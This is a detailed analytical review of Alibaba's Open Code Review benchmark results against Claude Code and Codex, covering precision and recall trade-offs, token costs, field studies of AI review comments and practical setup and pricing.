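The paper's text gives 4,580 as the number of comments Claude Code wrote with Claude-4.6-Opus, but its table gives 5,980. The table is almost certainly right, because 435 matches in 5,980 comments give a precision of 7.3%, close to the reported 7.2%, while 435 in 4,580 would give 9.5%. Using 4,580 would raise Claude Code's SEM-F1 only to about 14.3%, which wouldn't change the ranking.

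### The price of 134 more matches

The gap between Open Code Review and Claude Code is largest when both use Claude-4.6-Opus. Open Code Review posted 301 comments that matched a listed problem and 588 that did not. Claude Code posted 435 that matched and 5,545 that did not. Claude Code therefore had 134 more matches and 4,957 more unmatched comments, or 37 for each additional match. If a programmer needs two minutes to dismiss an unmatched comment, they would spend 74 minutes dismissing comments for each additional match.

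For a typical pull request, that means about 30 comments from Claude Code, of which two match, and four or five from Open Code Review, of which one or two match. Few programmers would read 30 comments carefully on every change, but a team whose code handles payments or medical doses might well spend 74 minutes to catch another serious fault. Li and colleagues don't say how serious the additional matches were, although AACR-Bench labels each listed problem by type.

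They also don't report how many problems both tools found. Claude Code's 435 matches may include all, some or none of Open Code Review's 301, so running both would have matched between 435 and 736 problems. Without knowing the overlap, a team can't tell whether the second tool would be worth running.

SEM-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A more general formula, F-beta, lets the user choose the weight:

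F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is the ordinary F1. With β = 2, recall counts as twice as important as precision. To find the weight at which the two tools tie, it helps to divide by the numerator, which turns the equation into a sum of reciprocals. The tools have the same score when β²/recall + 1/precision is the same for both:

β²/0.200 + 1/0.339 = β²/0.289 + 1/0.0723

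This simplifies to 5.00β² + 2.95 = 3.46β² + 13.83, so β² is about 7.07 and β about 2.7. Claude Code scores higher only if a team considers recall more than about 2.7 times as important as precision. Open Code Review leads 21.8% to 18.1% at β = 2, a common choice when misses matter more than false alarms, while Claude Code leads 22.2% to 20.9% at β = 3.

For the other four models, the two tools tie at a β between 2.3 and 2.6. Open Code Review's advantage over Claude Code on this list therefore doesn't depend on F1's exact balance of precision and recall, and only a strong preference for recall would reverse it.

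### A smaller gap with Claude-4.8-Opus

With Claude-4.8-Opus, Claude Code posted six comments per pull request, a fifth as many as with Claude-4.6-Opus, and its precision more than doubled. Open Code Review also posted fewer comments, at 2.3 per pull request. Its precision rose slightly, but its recall fell from 20.0% to 11.7%, and its lead in SEM-F1 shrank from 13.5 percentage points to 3.8.

With Claude-4.8-Opus, Claude Code matched only 15 more problems than Open Code Review and posted 720 more unmatched comments. That is 48 for each additional match, a higher ratio than with Claude-4.6-Opus. But a programmer would read only about four more comments per pull request, compared with about 25 more with Claude-4.6-Opus. Someone who already uses Claude Code with Claude-4.8-Opus would therefore notice much less difference after switching to Open Code Review than the headline figure of "2.17×"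 suggests, since that figure comes from the older model.

The results with the two Opus models also show how much SEM-F1 depends on the number of comments. Within Open Code Review, Claude-4.8-Opus had the highest precision of the six models but tied for the lowest SEM-F1. AACR-Bench lists 7.5 problems per pull request on average, so a reviewer that posts 2.3 comments can't have recall above 31%, even if every comment is right. A team that wants only a few reliable comments might prefer Claude-4.8-Opus despite its low SEM-F1.

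### What if the unmatched comments are right?

These calculations count every unmatched comment as a false alarm, but the list of accepted comments is incomplete. Missing entries affect the two tools differently because, with Claude-4.6-Opus, Claude Code has more than nine times as many unmatched comments as Open Code Review.

Suppose the 200 pull requests contain 2,500 real problems instead of 1,505, and one in ten of each tool's unmatched comments describes a different one of the missing problems. Open Code Review would then have about 360 correct comments, with 40.5% precision and 14.4% recall. Claude Code would have about 990, with 16.6% precision and 39.6% recall. Claude Code would have the higher F1, at 23.3% compared with 21.2% for Open Code Review.

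The two shares are unlikely to be equal, though. Open Code Review's comments match the list far more often, so its unmatched comments are probably right more often too. If one in six of those unmatched comments is right and Claude Code's share stays at one in ten, Open Code Review keeps a narrow lead. Claude Code's thousands of comments may also include repeats, which would lower the number of different problems it found.

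Engineers could settle this by judging, say, 100 unmatched comments from each tool without knowing which tool wrote them, but Li and colleagues report no such check. Their result is strong evidence that Open Code Review's comments are more often right, but weaker evidence that it is the better reviewer overall.

### The comparison with Codex

With GPT-5.5, Open Code Review beat Codex on both precision and recall, so its F-score is higher for any β. It matched 160 more problems and posted 302 more unmatched comments, fewer than two for each additional match, which most programmers would accept.

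Li and colleagues write that their tool's advantage "stems from precision, not recall inflation". That is true against Claude Code, but the tool's recall was more than three times Codex's, while its precision was only 1.15 times as high.

Codex posted 266 comments, or 1.3 per pull request. Even if all of them had matched, its recall would have been 17.7% and its SEM-F1 30%. Li and colleagues suggest that Codex's single agent stops early on most pull requests, but give no data on when it stopped. Codex would also post few comments if it were instructed to report only serious problems, and it would then lose recall for leaving out the minor suggestions that make up much of the list.

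Codex also made few comments in another test. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) ran both tools on 184 other pull requests and counted 324 comments from Codex, or 1.8 per pull request, and 1,336 from Claude Code, or 7.3 per pull request.

Li and colleagues limited the comparison to one model, citing compatibility and the cost of testing, and the way they built the list may put Codex at a disadvantage. The true margin could therefore be different, but these limits probably don't explain all of a threefold difference in recall.

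### Why was Claude Code so talkative?

In January, Claude Code posted about 380 comments with Claude-4.5-Sonnet. In August, it posted between 1,200 and 5,980 on the same pull requests, depending on the model. The instructions had changed completely between the two tests.

Zhang and colleagues wrote their own instructions for Claude Code in January. They forbade uncertain and stylistic comments and allowed only one comment per problem. Before posting, Claude Code had to start a separate agent for each suspected problem and have it confirm the problem "with high confidence".

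In August, Li and colleagues used the built-in `/code-review` command, which has a broader purpose. According to Anthropic, it looks for bugs and also suggests ways to reuse, simplify or speed up code. It uses the session's effort level unless the user chooses another for the review. Low effort gives fewer, higher-confidence findings, while the levels from high to max give broader coverage and "may include uncertain findings".

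Li and colleagues don't report which effort level they used. Anthropic (2026) says in its late May release notes that Claude-4.8-Opus runs at high effort in Claude Code by default. If Li and colleagues kept the default, they tested Claude Code with that model at a setting meant to find more problems with less certainty, but compared it mainly on a score that penalises uncertain comments. A run at low effort would be a fairer test for a team that wants few false alarms.

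The command was also new. It was called `/simplify` until version 2.1.147, and Anthropic was still changing what it checked in the weeks before version 2.1.169. On Hacker News in May, a member of the Claude Code team who signs as Boris described its default as a balanced review that looks for bugs, duplication and poor code quality. The command starts several agents that examine different aspects of the change, such as what it removed or how it affects the tests.

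Effort and purpose can't explain everything, because Claude-4.6-Opus wrote five times as many comments as Claude-4.8-Opus when run with the same command. The default effort may have differed between the two, or the newer model may be better at leaving out weak findings.

The January result suggests that a Claude Code user can get much of Open Code Review's precision by changing the instructions. With strict instructions and an older model, Claude Code had 39.9% precision, 10.1% recall and an F1 of 16.1%. Open Code Review had similar results with Claude-4.8-Opus, with 37.8% precision, 11.7% recall and an F1 of 17.9%. Claude Code's January score was also higher than all five of its August scores.

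But Claude-4.5-Sonnet may have had an advantage because it helped write the list. The same instructions worked badly with the other four models in January. Open Code Review had at least 25% precision with six models from five developers. That consistency may be the tool's most useful result for a team that doesn't use Anthropic's models.

### Does the design explain the lead?

Li and colleagues call the improvement with Claude-4.6-Opus "attributable solely to system design" because both tools used the same model. The comparison rules out the model as the cause, but "system design" then covers every other difference, including the wording of the instructions, the review rules, the search tools, the division into files, the reflection step and possibly the effort level.

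Some of these are Alibaba's distinctive ideas, and others are ordinary choices that a user could copy in five minutes. The built-in rules cover correctness, security, performance and maintainability, the same categories as the list. If most of the gain came from those rules, a programmer could paste them into Claude Code and keep using it.

The usual way to find out is an ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time and repeat the test. The paper contains none. Four would be particularly informative:

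- Replace the rules with a single general instruction to review the file.
- Give the agent a shell in place of its six tools.
- Have one agent review the whole pull request instead of one agent per file.
- Leave out the reflection step.

Cost is a weak excuse for omitting the four ablations. Open Code Review with Claude-4.6-Opus used about 385,000 tokens per pull request, or 77 million for all 200. The matching run of Claude Code used about 1.13 billion. If each ablation used about as many tokens as the full tool, all four would have needed 308 million, little more than a quarter of what the Claude Code run used.

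Another test would be to run Claude Code in delegation mode, which keeps Open Code Review's file selection and rules but not its agent. If the results were close to those of the full program, most of Open Code Review's advantage would come from the file selection and rules. If they were close to those of `/code-review`, most of it would come from the agent and the later checks.

The paper also lacks a plain-prompt baseline like the one in January. The best plain-prompt score then was 16.0%, with GLM-4.7, so a newer model given a plain prompt might well have beaten Claude Code's August scores. The newer GLM-5.1 scored 20.4% in Open Code Review. Open Code Review's advantage over a plain prompt may therefore be a few percentage points, part of which would come from the better model.

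Switching from Claude Code to Open Code Review raised SEM-F1 by an average of 8.4 points across the five shared models. Within Open Code Review, the best and worst models were 7.2 points apart, so the two effects are about the same size, although Li and colleagues conclude that system design contributes more to review quality than model choice. Starting from Claude Code with Claude-4.8-Opus, switching to Open Code Review added 3.8 points, and then switching to the older Opus model added another 7.2.

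They also claim that their design produces "deeper review", meaning it finds problems that depend on other parts of the repository. AACR-Bench labels these problems, so the researchers could have reported recall on them separately. They published only overall recall, which was higher for Claude Code.

### One run of each review

Li and colleagues averaged five runs of the judge, but they do not report repeating the reviews themselves, which probably vary more.

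Treating each comment as an independent draw gives a rough estimate of how much the SEM-F1 gaps could vary by chance. With Claude-4.6-Opus, the gap is 13.5 percentage points, about ten times its standard error of about 1.3 points. With Claude-4.8-Opus, the gap is only 2.7 times its standard error of about 1.4 points. Comments on the same pull request aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is greater.

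Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the overall result, especially as all six comparisons point the same way. But with Claude-4.8-Opus, another run could easily produce a lead of two points or five.

### Tokens and time

The claim that Open Code Review uses 5 to 15 times fewer tokens than Claude Code is correct for the measured runs. The ratio was 5.4 with GLM-5.1, 14.7 with Claude-4.6-Opus, and in between for the other three models. In the November README, Alibaba says Open Code Review uses about one ninth as many tokens, which matches the total for the five models. Claude Code's averages add up to 22.4 million tokens and Open Code Review's to 2.5 million.

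EconoTimes wrote in November that general-purpose agents, including Claude Code, used about nine times as many tokens as Open Code Review and found more of the known issues. That is true of Claude Code, but Codex used only 1.2 times as many tokens as Open Code Review and did not find more of the issues.

Codex looks less efficient when token use is measured per matched problem. It used about 1.4 million tokens for each one, compared with 361,000 for Open Code Review with the same model. With Claude-4.6-Opus, Claude Code used about 2.6 million and Open Code Review used 256,000.

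Li and colleagues credit three design choices for the savings: fixed file selection, limits on how much text a tool can return, and separate agents for separate files, which avoid one very long conversation. The third choice doesn't explain the savings over Claude Code well if Claude Code's command already divides the work among several agents. Those agents examine the same change from different angles, so they may each read much of the same code.

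The effort level could also account for part of the difference. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort determines how long the model thinks, how many files it reads and how much it checks. Claude Code used 2.7 times as many tokens with Claude-4.6-Opus as with Claude-4.8-Opus, even though the command was the same. Without knowing the effort setting, we can't tell how much of the saving comes from Alibaba's design.

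Using a ninth of the tokens may not cut the bill to a ninth, because recently processed tokens are often cheaper than new ones and the paper doesn't count the two separately. If 90% of Claude Code's tokens and half of Open Code Review's were billed at a tenth of the normal rate, Claude Code with Claude-4.6-Opus would still cost about 5 times as much as Open Code Review, down from nearly 15 times.

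The researchers did not test merging the results of several Open Code Review runs. Three runs with Claude-4.6-Opus would use about a fifth of the tokens of one Claude Code review. Since repeated reviews find partly different problems, the merged report might include as many of them as Claude Code's, with far fewer comments. Precision would probably fall, because each run would also add its own false alarms.

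Open Code Review was faster in every comparison. It took a ninth of Claude Code's time with Claude-4.6-Opus and a little over half with Qwen3.7-Max, but it was only seven seconds faster than Codex, which is too small a difference to matter. The times also depend on how fast each provider's servers were. That may be why Deepseek-V4-Pro took almost five times as long as Claude-4.6-Opus in Open Code Review while using about the same number of tokens.

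### Newer models

By December 2026, newer models had replaced the strongest ones in the test. Anthropic now offers Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 series. Claude Code, Codex and Open Code Review have also changed. Nobody seems to have published a new comparison of the three, and the figures in Alibaba's November README are still consistent with the August results.

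Other vendors have tested newer models in their own products. *GPT-6 Astra in code review* (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, 2026) reports that the model caught about 4% more labelled bugs in CodeRabbit's evaluation. This gives some idea of how much a better model can improve a specialised reviewer, but it doesn't show whether Open Code Review would gain as much or whether Codex would gain more.

The August test has only one case of a newer model replacing an older one from the same family, the two Opus models. With the newer one, Claude Code's precision more than doubled, its token use fell by almost two thirds, and Open Code Review's lead shrank by nearly ten points. If later models also raise fewer false alarms, a tool built to suppress those alarms will have less to offer. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the effort level may have differed between them.

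An outside team could repeat the comparison using the program that Zhang and colleagues published. It would learn most by running Claude Code at both low and high effort with the same current model. If low effort brought Claude Code's precision close to Open Code Review's, most of the August gap would be due to a setting that any user can change.

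## What do other tests and field studies show?

No team outside Alibaba seems to have published a full test of Open Code Review. The only outside run with numbers is one programmer's trial on ten pull requests. Tests of similar tools and records from companies that use AI reviewers give indirect evidence about how much a score depends on the test and how often programmers act on a reviewer's comments.

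### Outside runs of the tool

The programmer's June run on a public benchmark had recall of about 74% and precision of about 12%. The August test by Li and colleagues had much lower recall, at most 20%, and higher precision, at least 25%.

The length of the answer list could explain much of this reversal. Recall divided by precision equals the number of comments a tool posts per entry on the list. That ratio was about 6 in the June run and 0.6 on AACR-Bench with Claude-4.6-Opus, where the tool posted 889 comments for a list of 1,505 entries.

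When a test lists only a few bugs per change, a tool that posts many comments can easily reach high recall but not high precision. If a change has one listed bug and the tool posts six comments, its precision can't exceed 17%, even if the other five comments are useful. The two results may therefore conflict less than they seem to, but ten pull requests are too few to confirm either.

A larger outside study on AACR-Bench is under way, but it does not include Alibaba's tool. osolmaz plans to run 12 trials on each of 57 pull requests from the benchmark, 684 in total, with Codex and several other models. In a pilot on five pull requests, two configurations with DeepSeek models failed to produce a valid result in 40% to 60% of trials, while GPT-5.6 Luna completed all of its trials. Anyone could add Open Code Review by converting its JSON output into the format the test requires.

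The competing products keep changing. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic launched a beta version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub. The August results for Claude Code's review command don't apply to Claude Ship.

### Planted bugs and real comments

OpenQodex, an open-source reviewer from the software-testing company Qodex, also combines fixed steps with an agent. It first runs conventional scanners on the changed files. Then it starts a separate Claude Code or Codex session to look for problems, and another to confirm or refute each one. A script checks the lines the reviewer quotes against the code.

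*OpenQodex* (박, 2026) reports very different results for the tool on two tests. Qodex planted 51 bugs and ran the review three times. With Claude Code as the reviewer, the tool found an average of 43 to 50 bugs per run (84.3% to 98.0%), depending on the version. On AACR-Bench, it placed a comment within one line of only 10.7% to 27.7% of the listed problems.

Part of the gap comes from what the two lists contain. One contains planted bugs, which are definite, known faults. AACR-Bench lists every kind of comment that engineers accepted, and 42% of those comments concern maintainability and readability. A tool that looks only for bugs would miss most of the comments in that 42%.

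That can't be the whole explanation. If OpenQodex had ignored all the maintainability comments and found everything else, its recall would be 58%, assuming the pull requests it reviewed had the same mix as the full set. A recall of 27.7% means it also missed about half of the remaining problems, and a recall of 10.7% means it missed more than four fifths of them.

Real problems are probably harder to find than planted ones, because many depend on how a particular project works or on what its reviewers consider important. Other tests that use real review comments also produce low scores. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight models given the diffs of 350 pull requests found between 15% and 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Open Code Review's recall of 12% to 20% is low, but not unusual for this kind of test.

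The scoring rule for the AACR-Bench figures causes errors in both directions. It counts a comment about the wrong problem as correct if it is on the right line, which makes the score too high. In the January experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about a third of DeepSeek's comments were on the right lines, but only a ninth also had the right meaning. The rule also counts a correct comment three lines away as a miss, which makes the score too low. A programmer would still understand "this value can be null" if it appeared beside the call instead of the definition.

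For these reasons, OpenQodex's figures of 10.7% to 27.7% can't be compared with Open Code Review's recall, even though the ranges overlap. 박 adds that the two projects used different models and different selections of pull requests.

The high score on planted bugs shows how many bugs the tool found, but not how many false alarms it raised or how much it adds to Claude Code. Qodex's test program can run Claude Code's own `/code-review` command on the same bugs, but as of late October the published results did not include that comparison. If the plain command also found 90% of the bugs, the scanners and the second session would have contributed very little.

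### Sellers that test their own products

GitHub released its own benchmark in October. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes it as testing code review agents on representative GitHub pull requests, with correct answers from several sources and a calibrated evaluation. Representative pull requests would improve on AACR-Bench, which has no clean changes.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has an unrelated test also called ReviewBench. In *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench*, Hollon (2026) explains that LangChain built the test from trusted reviewers' comments on its own code because public benchmarks don't reflect its internal standards.

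*깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026) reports that GitHub replaced the single strong reviewer in its own tool, Copilot, with several independent ones, up to eight. They examine the same change and combine their findings into one review. On a budget of $3, a mix of models caught 66.2% of critical bugs, up from 61.3%, apparently on GitHub's ReviewBench.

Adding a second model catches about one more critical bug in every 20. Open Code Review calls one backend model per review, so a team would have to run it twice with different models and merge the comments to get the same benefit. Whether that is worthwhile also depends on how many false alarms the second model adds, which the share of bugs caught doesn't measure.

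GitHub has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells the reviewer it tests. The title of GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* indicates the size of that business. A seller that builds a benchmark chooses the pull requests, decides which bugs count as critical, and can adjust its product to raise the score. Publishing the benchmark helps because competitors can then run it themselves.

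A tool's score can change a lot when a competitor tests it. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* reports that the review company Greptile measured its own recall at 82%. When a rival, Augment Code, later tested Greptile on the same five repositories, its score fell to 45%. With 50 bugs, the 82% figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The two companies probably used different settings, versions or rules for what counts as a match. DeepSource also sells a review tool, so it benefits from doubts about the others.

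Several of these benchmarks are not fully independent. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* points out that tests by Greptile, Augment Code and Martian are all based on the same collection of 50 pull requests, so doing well on all three is weaker evidence than doing well on three unrelated tests. CodeReviewBench uses a separate set of 30 pull requests with 95 confirmed bugs, but it runs each model only once and compares models inside one fixed program rather than finished products.

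Alibaba's August test has the same conflict of interest. Open Code Review is free, but its developers helped build the benchmark and ran the competing products themselves. Greptile's two scores are a good reason to wait for an independent test before relying on the exact size of Open Code Review's lead.

### The study of 3,109 pull requests

Li and colleagues cite one field study, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026), as evidence that existing agents produce "noisy, low-quality feedback". The study analysed 3,109 pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of changes that coding agents wrote. Its main comparison uses the 2,456 that reviewers commented on without formally approving the change, dismissing a review or requesting changes.

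| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only agents | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| More agents than people | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Equal numbers | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% | 17.7% |
| More people than agents | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

The gap between the first and last rows is 23 percentage points, too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the agents' reviews made pull requests fail. Many projects run an agent automatically on every change, while people choose which changes to review. If maintainers ignore a change they already don't want, it ends up in the "only agents" row, but it would have failed regardless of the agent's review.

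An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose reviews have no influence on the outcome of 1,000 pull requests. Maintainers merge 80% of the 600 promising ones and 30% of the 400 unpromising ones. An agent comments on all 1,000. People prefer the promising ones, so they comment on 450 of those and 100 of the others.

Maintainers then merge 390 of the 550 pull requests that people commented on (71%) and 210 of the 450 that only the agent commented on (47%). The 24-point gap is almost the same as in the study, although neither the agent nor the people changed anything.

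The middle rows also fit this explanation. When both agents and people commented, maintainers merged 63% of the pull requests overall. Where people outnumbered agents, the rate was almost the same as for people alone. If noisy agents made programmers give up, merge rates should have been lower in these groups too. The lack of a human reviewer seems to matter more than the presence of an agent, though it may simply reflect a lack of interest in the change.

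Whether a pull request gets merged is also a poor measure of how good its review was. If an agent finds a fatal flaw and persuades the author to withdraw the change, the review was successful, but the study counts the pull request as abandoned.

Chowdhury and colleagues tried to test the role of noise directly by examining the 98 pull requests that only agents had reviewed and that were closed without merging. Using keywords and a manual check, they classified comments about matters such as crashes, security holes, performance or maintainability as "signal". In 59 of the 98, signal made up no more than 30% of the comments. They concluded that noise contributed substantially to abandonment.

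That conclusion needs a comparison with the 127 agent-only pull requests that maintainers merged, and the study doesn't include one. If those contained just as much noise, noise can't explain why the others failed. The agents are also a mixed group. The most common, on 36 of the 98, was GitHub's security bot, which posts alerts from code scanners and has little in common with Open Code Review. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that correlation doesn't imply causation.

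Li and colleagues can use the study to show that many automatic comments don't mention a serious problem, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that a less noisy reviewer would get more changes merged.

### How often do programmers act on comments?

Outcomes for individual comments are more informative than outcomes for whole pull requests, but companies measure them differently. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) lists several measures from industrial studies, including whether the code changed afterwards, whether a human reviewer passed the comment on to the author, and whether someone marked it as resolved. The paper gives an estimated resolution rate of nearly 40% for Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against written best practices.

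*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) gives a rate of 73.8% for an AI reviewer at the appliance maker Beko. *BitsAI-CR* (2025), ByteDance's paper on its internal reviewer, instead measures how often programmers later changed the code that a comment had flagged. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examines how programmers responded to CodeRabbit.

| Reviewer | What the researchers counted | Result |
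|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer at Beko | Comments marked as resolved | 73.8% |
| Google's AutoCommenter | Comments resolved, estimated | Nearly 40% |
| CodeRabbit | Reviews that programmers accepted | 36.4% |
| ByteDance's AI reviewer | Flagged code that later changed | About 15%, rising to 26.7% |
| Human reviewers at ByteDance | Flagged code that later changed | 35% to 46% |

The Beko figure doesn't mean that its reviewer was nearly three times as good as ByteDance's. A programmer can mark a comment as resolved because the problem is fixed, because the comment is wrong, or just to clear the list before merging. ByteDance's measure misses repairs made in another file and counts flagged lines that somebody deleted for an unrelated reason.

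In an earlier analysis that Chowdhury and colleagues cite, programmers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from review agents. Published rates for AI comments therefore range from about 1% to 74%, so a figure from one product, under one definition, is almost useless for predicting how programmers would treat Open Code Review's comments.

ByteDance's data are the most useful because they show how often both human and AI reviewers' comments led to changes. Even the human reviewers' comments did so less than half the time. The AI reviewer's rate stayed around 15% for the first ten weeks, although its precision was improving. It began to rise steadily in week 14, when the team removed rules that programmers tended to ignore, and reached 26.7% by week 18.

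ByteDance's developers assessed their system's precision at about 75%, but programmers changed the flagged code at most about a quarter of the time. Many comments must therefore have been correct but not worth acting on. Still, 102 of 137 surveyed users said they valued the tool.

For CodeRabbit, programmers rejected 56.3% of the reviews and started a discussion about another 7.3%. They mostly objected that a suggestion was invalid or conflicted with the project's coding conventions. Acceptance has risen steadily since the product's release, but conflicts with conventions account for a growing share of rejections. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* concludes that the tool is improving technically but still has trouble following each project's conventions.

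This somewhat supports Open Code Review's project rules, which let a team write down its habits for the model. It is also a reason not to expect too much from the reflection step, because a comment can recommend a style the team dislikes without contradicting the diff. In the CodeRabbit study, small language models could learn from past responses which reviews programmers were likely to reject. A filter like that could catch such comments.

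Explicit votes are another possible measure, and GitHub tracks them for Copilot, but they cover only some of the comments. Atlassian's reviewer, RovoDev, has posted more than 40,000 comments a month. *HalluJudge* collected 2,000 of them, and only 557 had a reaction from a programmer. Programmers who react may be unusually pleased or annoyed, so opinions of the other 72% of comments could be quite different.

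OpenAI automatically reviews every internal pull request and reports that its reviewer has caught problems serious enough to block a launch. The company accepted somewhat lower recall to get fewer false alarms, because programmers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. Alibaba made the same choice for the same reason. The choice is more credible because two companies made it, but neither has published a comparison of how programmers treat a reviewer that comments rarely and one that comments often.

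The newest deployment is of a different Alibaba program, Kitta, which reviews changes for the Linux-based operating system project OpenAnolis. *代码审查进化*, an October 2026 account of a talk by Zhou Yuanhang of Alibaba Cloud, describes how Kitta extracts a project's review standards and typical mistakes from its history and uses them to judge new changes. Kitta has reviewed more than 70,000 patches, with a "gate accuracy" of 97% and a merge rate of 62%.

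Neither number measures how often programmers act on Kitta's comments. Gate accuracy can also be high without much skill. If 95% of patches deserve to pass, a gate that passes everything is right 95% of the time. More relevantly, adapting Kitta to a project improved review quality by 17.0% to 31.6% across six technical fields. This again supports using project-specific rules, although Kitta builds its standards from thousands of past reviews, while Open Code Review's users have to write their own.

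### Code written by AI

Chowdhury and colleagues studied only pull requests from coding agents. Without human-written changes for comparison, their study can't show whether AI reviewers do better or worse on AI-written code. The acceptance rates from ByteDance, Beko and CodeRabbit don't separate AI-written from human-written code.

Chowdhury and colleagues mention a risk specific to AI-written code. Review agents often check code written by the same provider's models and might share their blind spots. The study didn't measure this. Users of Open Code Review can avoid the risk by choosing a model from a different provider.

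The size of a code change may matter as much as who or what wrote it. *代码审查进化* cites figures from DORA, a research programme on software delivery, according to which the average pull request grew by 154% as AI-assisted programming spread, while bug rates rose by 9% and review time by 91%. With the same growth, a 400-line change would become 1,016 lines, just above the largest in AACR-Bench. More AI-written code could therefore mean that a growing share of changes are larger than those on which Alibaba has tested its tool.

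## What does a team take on by running it?

A team that runs Open Code Review has to pay for a model, send its code to that model, read the comments and maintain the rules. Programmers can start reviews by hand, or have an automated check or a coding agent start them.

### One review from installation to result

The program needs Git 2.41 or later. Most users install it through npm, a JavaScript package manager, with the command `npm install -g @alibaba-group/open-code-review`. The `@alibaba-group/` prefix matters because at least two unrelated products have the same name and also run as `ocr`. One is by the GitHub user spencermarx, and the other, described in Open Code Review's *Documentation*, scores code quality from 0 to 100.

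The user then runs `ocr config provider` and `ocr config model` and enters a key, and the program tests the connection. According to Alibaba's June README, the program can also read Claude Code's settings from the user's shell start-up files. Someone who has never entered a key might therefore be charging reviews to an existing Anthropic account.

To review a branch called `discounts`, a programmer could run two commands:

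```
ocr review --preview --from main --to discounts
ocr review --from main --to discounts --format json --output result.json
```

The first command lists the files without calling the model. The second reviews all changes made since the branch split from `main`. The programmer can add `--background` with a sentence about the purpose of the change.

Plain `ocr review` covers all uncommitted changes, including new files that the programmer hasn't added to Git, so it could send a scratch script with a password in it to the model provider.

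For the earlier example of a discount method that starts returning null, the result might contain this entry:

```json
{
  "path": "src/DiscountService.java",
  "start_line": 42,
  "end_line": 42,
  "category": "bug",
  "severity": "high",
  "content": "InvoiceBuilder subtracts this value without a null check.",
  "existing_code": "return null;",
  "suggestion_code": "return 0;"
}
```

If both line numbers are 0, the program couldn't place the comment. Alibaba's November instructions for coding agents list four severity levels, from critical to low, which help a reader decide which comments to look at first. But Li and colleagues didn't measure severity, so their test doesn't show how reliable the labels are. The instructions also describe a `--no-filter` option, which keeps the comments the reflection step would delete.

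### A check on every pull request

OpenCodeReview's example GitHub Actions workflow from June starts a review when someone opens a pull request, reopens it or pushes new commits to it. A comment that begins with `/open-code-review` also starts one. The workflow installs the program, runs it and posts the review comments beside the code, where a programmer can apply a suggested fix with one click. Alibaba also documents integrations for GitLab, GitFlic and Gerrit.

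The example workflow has several defaults worth checking before a team copies it. If the team doesn't name a model, the workflow uses GPT-4o, which is much older than any model in the August test. The workflow also turns off the model's thinking mode for compatibility, which could make reviews worse.

The workflow installs the latest version each time unless the team specifies one. A fixed version prevents an update from suddenly breaking reviews, as happened to Ionix with Codex. But Alibaba supports only the latest version, so the team then has to plan regular updates.

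Pull requests from forks may also fail because the example looks for the source branch in the main repository, where a fork's branch doesn't exist. In the June README, Alibaba recommends identifying the change by its commit number instead.

The example posts comments but includes no way to block a merge. To block merges on critical findings, a team would need to add a step that reads the severity labels. Blocking merges this way would probably hold up many sound changes, because most of the tool's comments in the August test matched no listed problem.

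### A plug-in for a coding agent

A programmer can also ask Claude Code, Codex or another coding agent to run Open Code Review. The plug-in gives the agent instructions to summarise the purpose of the change, run `ocr` and sort the comments by severity. The agent leaves out low-severity comments that look wrong or trivial.

The agent may also fix the code. Under Alibaba's November instructions, it applies fixes if the user asked for a "review and fix" and otherwise has to ask first. The June README describes a Claude Code command that "automatically filters and fixes issues", so a team may want to check how its installed version behaves. The agent's permission settings prevent unwanted edits more reliably than the instructions, which a model may not follow.

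A coding agent that applied every suggestion would probably damage working code. But coding agents can usually run the tests, which Open Code Review's own agent can't, so they may reject some false comments. Their fixes are new code that remains unreviewed until someone runs the review again.

This setup normally uses two models, one in Open Code Review and one in the coding agent, and the team pays for both. A Claude Code subscription doesn't cover the model in Open Code Review. Delegation mode needs only the coding agent's model, but the work still counts towards that agent's usage limits.

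### What would 1,000 pull requests cost?

Li and colleagues measured an average of 385,000 tokens per review with Claude-4.6-Opus. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 pull requests a month once each would use 385 million tokens, so every dollar in the average price per million tokens would add $385 to the monthly bill.

Providers charge different prices for input (the text the model reads), output (the text it writes) and cached input (text it has recently processed). Li and colleagues report only the total, so this table assumes the share of each. The prices are also invented, and a team would need to replace them with its provider's current prices.

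| Type of token | Assumed share | Tokens | Invented price per million | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 35% | 134.75 million | $4.00 | $539 |
| Cached input | 60% | 231 million | $0.40 | $92 |
| Output | 5% | 19.25 million | $20.00 | $385 |
| Total | 100% | 385 million | | $1,016 |

Output makes up 5% of the tokens but 38% of the cost. Without the discount for cached input, the total would be $1,848.

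A model that uses more tokens can still be cheaper. GLM-5.1 averaged 743,000 tokens per review, so with the same shares it would cost less than Claude-4.6-Opus if its prices were below about 52% of Claude's.

The number of reviews may affect the bill more than the price of each one. The GitHub example reviews the whole pull request again after every push. If programmers push new commits twice after opening each pull request, 1,000 pull requests lead to 3,000 reviews, and the bill rises to about $3,050. A team can avoid these automatic repeat reviews by removing the push trigger and requesting later reviews with a comment.

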